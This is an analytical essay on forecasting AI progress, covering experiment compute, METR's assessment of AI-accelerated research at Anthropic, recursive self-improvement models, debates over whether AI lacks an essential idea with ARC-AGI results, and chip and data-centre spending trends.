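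The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. A company with 10^25 operations to use for research could repeat them 250,000 times. If all its experiments were that size, it would run out of ideas worth testing long before it ran out of compute.

But researchers now need larger tests. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the typical innovation will take about 10^24 operations by 2028, and the same 10^25 operations would be enough for only ten. Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and most of the later checks that a method works in large models. The catalogue shows that a good idea can take little compute to demonstrate once somebody has it, but gives little indication of how much compute the search took.

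AI companies' accounts could fill that gap. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That total includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes also making public how such companies divide their compute, and provides a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A forecaster would need several such snapshots to see whether experiment compute grew faster than before when research sped up.

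### Did AI help double Anthropic's pace?

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing and staff. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

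Both figures are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.

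Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to its continuing over the next year. The finding about bottlenecks bears on the dispute about compute, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted some of the material, including the analysis behind it. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 times the labour gives a speed-up of 1.18 times in his own model, so either AI was helping far more by the autumn or something else was contributing.

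Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the first view. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If models are improving twice as fast and training compute isn't responsible, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, because the labour gain must be the square of the methods gain. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speedup to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, though people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

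Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this gives too little credit to experiment compute. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they have many more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. In Greenblatt's formula, when both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45 per cent. METR's 80 per cent for AI then falls to 44 per cent.

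This would also explain how Anthropic could double its pace with a modest gain in labour. Kwa's central estimate is that AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive. With that gain, Greenblatt's model gives an overall pace of 1.4 times the old one if experiment compute stays on its old path, and 2 times if experiment compute also rises to 2.5 times that path.

However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company may have found it hard to provide. To get more chips for experiments, Anthropic would have to buy them in a tight market or take them from training runs and paying customers. If it increased experiment compute less than proportionally, AI's share would be between 44 and 80 per cent.

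The two sides also define the cause slightly differently. The extra compute would have been less useful without AI's help, so METR could reasonably credit AI with some of the compute's contribution. Tadepalli's division is more informative for forecasting the effect of funding. Companies buy experiment compute, and if it contributed nearly half of the acceleration, a company that can't get more chips would see a much smaller acceleration.

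Google DeepMind reported a different experience in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed one unusually strong model to more compute and organisational investment. This fits the loop described above, in which faster coding alone has a limited effect on progress.

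DeepMind's account had changed by late November, when The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Progress may have sped up after the October figures, or he may have meant that AI contributed a lot without speeding it up. He gave his view in an interview and offered no new measurement, so the October report remains the better evidence about DeepMind.

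### When better AI speeds up its own improvement

So far, AI has helped as one more research input. But each new method can also make the next generation of AI systems that do research more capable or cheaper to run. To judge whether this could keep research accelerating without more money, forecasters use a parameter called r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If inputs grow by 30 per cent a year and efficiency by 60 per cent, r is 2. In the idea production function, r equals λ/(1 − φ).

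Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above one, because the larger workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and more time if r is below one. The table assumes that λ is one, that progress depends only on labour and that the first doubling takes six months.

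| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | About 500 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

An r above one leads to an explosion only when the technology does its own research. For Moore's law, r was about 5, since chip density grew 35 per cent a year while research effort grew 6.7 per cent. No explosion followed, because denser chips did little of the work of designing their successors.

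The threshold also rises if experiment compute is fixed and matters as much as Greenblatt thinks. Doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effective research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If Davidson is right that better algorithms also double the number of useful experiments, both inputs double and the threshold returns to one. An r of 1.5 could lead to an explosion or a slowdown, depending on who is right about large experiments.

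Scale-dependent innovation may make estimates of r too high, because part of the measured efficiency gain comes from larger training runs. Training compute would hardly grow during a software intelligence explosion, so companies would not get that part of the gain.

In November 2026, Davidson accepted this objection but argued that its effect is probably small for the short-term comparisons he thinks companies make. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the older methods would take 10^26 operations, so the newer methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests the newer methods at the 2025 scale instead, they are 2.5 times as efficient.

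Because r depends on growth rates, that correction lowers it by about a quarter. If research inputs were tripling each year, r would fall from 1.10 to 0.83, turning a forecast of an explosion into one of a slowdown. The correction matters much less if r is well above one, as Davidson believes.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead estimate the strength of the feedback by how much the productivity of AI research rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. From AI engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become four times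 as productive at 15 per cent per point and 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent.

By this estimate, AI companies need to keep buying inputs to maintain their pace. But Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger, and two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

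## Testing the claim that AI lacks an essential idea

All these estimates assume that researchers can keep improving the kind of AI system they already have. Some prominent researchers doubt this because they think general AI, a system that can learn to do any mental work people can do, needs an idea that nobody has found yet. If they are right, a funding surge would mostly buy better versions of systems that still fall short of general AI.

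### Four accounts of what is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI lacks a good *world model*, a part of the system that predicts the results of each possible action so that the system can plan before it acts. In a 2022 position paper, he argued that making language models bigger would not be enough. He proposed training networks on video to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, instead of every pixel. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on this approach.

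*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, proposed in 2019 to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs particular tasks. By this definition, a model that has memorised millions of solutions may still have little intelligence if it adapts poorly to unfamiliar problems.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that the missing idea is symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to variables, as algebra and computer programs do. The rule for addition works for any numbers, whereas a neural network trained on many sums may still get an unusual one wrong. In a 2020 paper, Marcus called for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In July 2025, after models had improved by running code, he wrote that this improvement had accidentally vindicated him.

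Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. His main evidence was that models generalise far worse than people, who can learn to drive in about ten hours. He added a few days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

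### The view that known methods are enough

Dario Amodei took the opposite view when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He said he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic things. These include compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working as training is scaled up.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, holds a view between the two. In December 2025 he said the company divided its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and that he expected to need both. He thinks scaling alone could conceivably be enough, but that one or two more breakthroughs are probably necessary. He has also suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

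### Making the claim testable

As with the existence proofs discussed earlier, forecasters can't use most of these arguments to predict what will happen by when. A claim that an idea is missing becomes testable in three steps.

1. Name a task that requires the missing idea, with a pass mark and limits on cost and outside help.
2. Fix a date, and list the methods that researchers already know.
3. If a system passes, record whether it did so because of more input, a new method, or help built around the model.

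Help of this kind usually comes from a *harness*, the software that controls what information a model keeps between steps and which tools it can use. To separate the harness's effect from the model's, researchers can run an old model in a new harness and a new model in an old one.

Suppose a sceptic gives known methods a 10 per cent chance of passing by the date, and an optimist gives them 70 per cent. If the methods pass, the odds that the optimist is right rise sevenfold. If they fail, the odds that the sceptic is right rise threefold, because the sceptic gave failure a 90 per cent chance and the optimist only 30 per cent. But if the sceptic decides after a pass that the task never needed the missing idea, the result can't count against the sceptic's view.

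Marcus has done more than most to make his forecasts testable. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task was to turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. The bet will show how far AI has come, but neither result will settle whether symbolic reasoning was the missing idea, because the two men didn't agree which tasks required it. Sutskever's claim is even harder to test, because he expects continued improvement and names no task that scaled-up models will fail.

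### What happened on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to meeting these conditions. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. People take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first version and five minutes on one from the second. The third version consists of small games with no instructions, and a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

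ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also sets pass marks in advance. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* required a score of 85 per cent on hidden puzzles, within limits on computing power.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, limited computing | 91.25% |
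| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best frontier model | About 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5 per cent as noise, so o3 in effect failed the second version of the test, although it scored 53 per cent on the first. IntuitionLabs lists the scores from December 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's later ARC-AGI-2 figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest and that four teams passed 85 per cent.

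The standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 gives every model the same simple harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

### Which methods raised the scores

Much of the early progress came from new methods. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, credit two of them with helping to raise the best contest score on the first version from 33 to 55.5 per cent in a year. One is test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle. The other uses neural networks to guide the search for a program that solves the puzzle.

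The main new method in 2025, which ARC Prize called the "Year of the Refinement Loop", was to have a system propose an answer, check it and revise it. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as GPT-5.2 Pro. Bigger pretraining runs don't explain GPT-5.2's result well either, since on OpenAI's measure its pretraining was little better than GPT-4's. The gain must have come mostly from later training and reasoning at length, both of which also use compute.

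The contest shows how much methods can improve results when computing is limited. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 to 91 per cent in a year. Part of this gain reflects inputs, because entrants could start from stronger open models that others had paid to train. But Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored about 36 per cent on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner.

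Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87 per cent and 76 per cent on the public leaderboards for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, respectively. It runs a compressed open model on a few chips, and separate agents write and test programs for each puzzle. Frieder attributes the system's performance to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

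Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by two models and found three systematic kinds of error behind their scores of less than 1 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the harness, which deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

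In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 95 per cent without changing its parameters. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and use the program to plan. The score somewhat overstates the system's ability, because developers can study the public games in advance, and the team reran games that went badly and kept the better score. Even so, the model did very well with this harness after looking incapable with another.

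This harness combines a world model with symbolic rules, so LeCun and Marcus can both claim some support from it. But the engineers got the missing ability by having an existing language model write code, without needing a new kind of network.

Two months later, a new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed much of the same ability in the standard setup, which uses a simple harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game and used it to track objects, record rules and plan moves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, calls it the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI hasn't said how much each of these contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether more input or a new method raised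 the standard score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

It is also debatable whether the adapted setup counts as outside help. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so the standard harness takes away something they normally rely on, but ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should manage without it. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which suggests that memory mattered more than long reasoning in these games.

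ARC-AGI offers less support for the strongest form of Marcus's claim. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a system with no neural network that scored 13 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.5 per cent, a few points more than the neural system scored alone. Symbolic methods can evidently be cheap and useful, but in the best systems a language model writes the symbolic part.

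### Can models choose good research?

The best evidence that AI still lacks something concerns research judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. A model had written the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had been confident and the scores differed clearly.

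The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50 per cent, about the level of chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests doesn't seem to imply this kind of judgement.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is hard to rank the models. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

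Other tests disagree about which part of research models find hard.

- *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature of four computing fields up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers researchers published in 2026. The models were better at finding the directions a field would take than at proposing the concrete approaches.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.
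- *TasteVal* (2026) has the best model ahead of human experts at designing experiments. Mowshowitz warns that the test may have serious flaws and that its answers may have leaked, though he doesn't expect research taste to hold AI back for long.

TASTE and *IdeaTaste* also measure agreement with people, so a model would lose marks for disagreeing with the researchers even if its judgement were better than theirs.

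Poor judgement could reflect a missing idea or a missing input. In ARC-AGI-3, a model finds out almost immediately whether a move worked. But the value of a research proposal may take years to emerge, and in TASTE even experts agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussion. Developers therefore have little to train on. Researchers could test this directly by collecting thousands of past proposals with known results, training a model on most of them and measuring how well it judges the rest. If its judgement improved steadily as the collection grew, the problem would be a shortage of data.

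### Learning from experience after training

Sutskever and Hassabis both consider continual learning an unsolved problem. People get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Test-time training does change them, though in the ARC contests only for one puzzle at a time.

In 2026 developers mostly worked around the problem by giving models better records. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they can reopen. The agents don't train any parameters on the test games. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the contest's paper prize, give a model its complete history and let it search that history with code.

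These records are enough for quick learning within a game. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize guessed that models might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. In ARC Prize's launch-day results, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels. By this measure, it passed the test of learning efficiency that Chollet made central to his definition.

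But the games are short, with fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't show whether notes can replace the skill a person builds up over months. To find out, an employer could give a model and a new recruit the same unfamiliar job for six months and compare how much each improves. If the model kept pace with the recruit by using its notes, continual learning would need better notes rather than a new theory. If the model's performance levelled off after a week however much it wrote down, Sutskever's case would be much stronger.

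### Moving the missing piece, and calling everything scaling

Sceptics can protect their view by naming a new missing piece after each success. ARC-AGI-1 lasted more than five years, but a model came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup within six months. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas rather than apply known ones.

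Replacing a beaten test isn't necessarily dishonest, since the old one may have been a poor measure. ARC Prize said in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove general intelligence, and it admitted that its guess about human efficiency was wrong. But after the 2025 contest, ARC Prize also wrote on its website, "New ideas still needed." Anyone who expected slow progress because of that statement should now have less confidence in similar warnings. The mathematical results of 2026 also make it harder to argue that invention requires an idea AI still lacks, although mathematicians can check a proof far more easily than most scientists can check a theory.

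Optimists make the opposite mistake when they attribute every success to scaling. Amodei's list is broad enough to include reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning also provides an objective that keeps working as training grows. But a forecaster who relied on the scaling laws of 2020 would have paid for bigger pretraining runs, which could have been a mistake. GPT-4.5 scored well below o3 despite better pretraining. Reasoning models, refinement loops and preserved memory were all new methods, though none was as radical as the sceptics had expected.

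Before seeing the scores on ARC-AGI-4, both sides could list the methods known today, including reinforcement learning, written notes, preserved reasoning and tools that run code. They could agree that a pass using only these methods would count against the claim that AI lacks an essential idea. If a system passes only with the help of a method that isn't on the list, the sceptics would have been right that AI needed a new idea, even if researchers found it within a year.

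## Turning the diagnosis into a forecast

A forecaster can estimate what a funding surge will do without settling whether the field lacks an idea. They can give each possibility a probability, work out what the surge would achieve in each case, and take a weighted average.

A forecaster can express known work as the number of years it would take at today's pace. A missing idea could be found in any year, and its *hazard rate* is the chance per year that somebody finds it, given that nobody has yet. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of finding the idea within t years is 1 − e^(−ht). Extra effort raises the rate, but usually less than proportionately.

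### A worked example

Suppose a field has 20 years of known work left at today's pace. Its budget quadruples, but higher wages and duplicated projects mean the real pace only doubles, so the work will take 10 years. The field may also lack an idea it needs. If so, suppose the hazard rate for finding that idea is 5 per cent a year before the surge, and its elasticity with respect to spending is 0.4. Quadrupling the budget multiplies the rate by 4^0.4, or 1.74, raising it to 8.7 per cent a year.

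The chance of reaching the goal within 15 years depends on how the idea fits in with the work.

- If no idea is missing, the field finishes in year 10, so the chance is 100 per cent.
- If researchers can look for the idea while engineers do the known work, they have the full 15 years to find it. The chance is 1 − e^(−0.087 × 15), or 73 per cent.
- If the engineers can't start without the idea, researchers have to find it within five years to leave ten for the work. The chance is 35 per cent.

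A forecaster who gives even odds that an idea is missing, and thinks the work would have to wait for it, should put the overall chance at 68 per cent. If the search for the idea and the work can happen at the same time, the overall chance is 86 per cent.

Without the surge the chance would be zero, since 20 years of work can't fit into 15. That zero baseline makes the surge look more powerful than it is. With a deadline of 25 years and work that has to wait for the idea, the surge raises the chance from 61 to 86 per cent.

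The first check is used to estimate the chance that an idea is missing, and the first and fourth together show how much known work remains. The second and third give the real pace, and the fifth helps estimate the elasticity. The hazard rate is the hardest number to estimate. If a field has had three comparable ideas in 60 years, 5 per cent a year is a reasonable starting estimate, but a long failed search should lower it. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent, which gives an average of 5.5 per cent. After ten years without success, the lower rate is more likely, and the average falls to 3.6 per cent.

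### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time for the case where the work has to wait for the idea. The starting point is 68 per cent.

| Input | Value in the example | Worse value | Chance | Better value | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an idea is missing | 50% | 80% | 48% | 20% | 87% |
| Real pace during the surge | 2 times | 1.25 times | 0% | 4 times | 79% |
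| Known work left | 20 years | 40 years | 0% | 10 years | 79% |
| Hazard rate before the surge | 5% | 2.5% | 60% | 10% | 79% |
| Elasticity of the hazard rate | 0.4 | 0 | 61% | 0.8 | 77% |

The pace and the amount of work matter most when the known work might not fit before the deadline. In this example, the field fails unless the pace rises by at least a third, whether or not an idea is missing. Once the work fits comfortably, the chance that an idea is missing matters most. The elasticity is the input people are least likely to agree on, but it changes the result by less than ten points either way.

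The zeros are too extreme, because nobody knows exactly how much work is left. Suppose the remaining work is equally likely to take 14, 20 or 32 years at today's pace. The chance of success then falls from 68 to 48 per cent, mainly because the longest case takes 16 years even with the surge. A forecaster who uses a single best guess for the remaining work will therefore often be overconfident.

### When the surge ends

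If the money runs out after six years and the field returns to its old pace, engineers who don't need to wait for an idea will have done 12 years' worth of work by then. They finish the other eight in year 14, just in time. If they do have to wait for an idea, the shorter surge cuts their chance of success from 35 to 4 per cent. The overall chance falls from 68 to 52 per cent. A four-year surge is too short in every case, because the work alone then takes 16 years.

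Finished work doesn't have to be repeated, but a failed search may leave the next year's chance of finding the idea no higher than before. Even with the surge, there is a 59 per cent chance that nobody finds the idea in the first six years, and until someone does, funders can do little with the money for the known work. A funder who suspects that an idea is missing should therefore pay for the search first and hold back the construction money.

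### If the growth of AI compute slows

Forecasters of frontier AI have mostly asked what will happen when spending grows more slowly. They often measure progress by *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task an AI agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and most of the tasks involve software.

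The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute grew at a similar rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links these trends with a model in which the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods, and experiment compute is the only input to finding better methods. If both kinds of compute grow together in this model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

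They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

The same figures give a rough forecast of a surge's effect. In the paper, the horizon is proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.454, and the efficiency of methods eventually rises almost in proportion to experiment compute. A permanent fourfold increase in both would therefore make the horizon about 3.4 times as long, equivalent to roughly a year of progress at the old rate.

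Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The horizon rose roughly as a power of compute, with some levelling off at the highest amounts. If returns do diminish, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent.

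The model's weak point is its assumption that compute causes all progress in methods. As with Moore's law, two smooth trends can't establish that. The model also leaves out research done by AI, an omission that was easier to defend in 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given this under a 4 per cent chance by November. If AI keeps taking over research, progress could continue while compute growth slows, though perhaps not for long if the extra research needs extra experiments.

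Measurement adds more uncertainty. METR says measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its established set of tasks, and a month of work is about ten times that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

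The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would move a forecast date by about eight months. The gap between tests and real work may be much larger. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, at 80 per cent reliability. At a seven-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap is about three years of progress.

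### How long chips and data centres take

Compute growth may slow even if investors stay keen, because bigger projects take longer to build. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated these delays.

| What an AI company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
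| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Edelman and Ho also expect investors to wait and see what each expansion earns before deciding on the next, so longer lead times delay that decision as well as the current project. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, or around 2035 with the delays.

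Investors who were sure of the returns would move faster. In Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), the best strategy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Edelman and Ho call this result dubious. An optional part of the model treats investors as uncertain and lets them learn from results, which should lead to more moderate spending. Builders can also beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

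In the worked example, the chance of success falls from 68 to 65 per cent if the surge takes two years to have any effect, and to 61 per cent if it takes five. The same delay reduces the chance more when the deadline is close.

### What spending in 2026 changes

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

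That would be a record, but spending would be growing more slowly. It has grown by about 70 per cent a year since 2024, and a rise from $730 billion to a trillion is 37 per cent. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, only the growth rate of compute matters, so the slowdown they describe could begin in 2027, a year earlier than they assumed. Capital spending is an imperfect guide to compute growth, though, because it includes warehouses and machines that serve customers, and because chips keep getting better for the price.

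Investors have been bolder than Edelman and Ho expected. By the end of September, Google had promised $924 billion in future purchases rather than waiting for results. The lead times look about right. Meta will begin leasing two data centre projects, expected to cost $41 billion, in 2028 and 2029. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft cut its plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, although its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

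The surge could also run short of money. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, and the four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months fell 70 per cent, to $62 billion. They can borrow, but lenders may be less patient than the companies' own managers.

### Why recent AI forecasts were too low

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that the largest misses came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions.

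| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

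The evidence suggests that the forecasters underestimated how much the spending would achieve more than how much companies would spend. In January the four large companies planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026, and by October they planned to spend about 14 per cent more. By the exponents above, 14 per cent more compute adds little more than a month of progress, while FrontierMath scores were more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast. His median forecast for revenue, $225 billion by the end of the year, may even prove too high. This evidence isn't conclusive, because he made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, before the January plans, and didn't say what spending he assumed.

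Todd's own explanations also concern how progress responds to inputs. He had hedged between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and the faster one continued. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the same hedge. In January she forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year. By early March, after a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, she had concluded that her forecast was much too low.

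Todd also misread the scale. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test is about as large as one from 10 to 20, because the odds of a correct answer roughly double in both cases. The best FrontierMath score was 2 per cent when forecasters made their predictions for 2025, and 40.7 per cent at the end of that year. If the odds grow by the same factor in 2026, the score will reach 96 per cent by the end of the year. Measuring 2025's growth from the 24 per cent that o3 soon reached, instead of from 2 per cent, gives 60 per cent, which is still nearly twice Todd's forecast.

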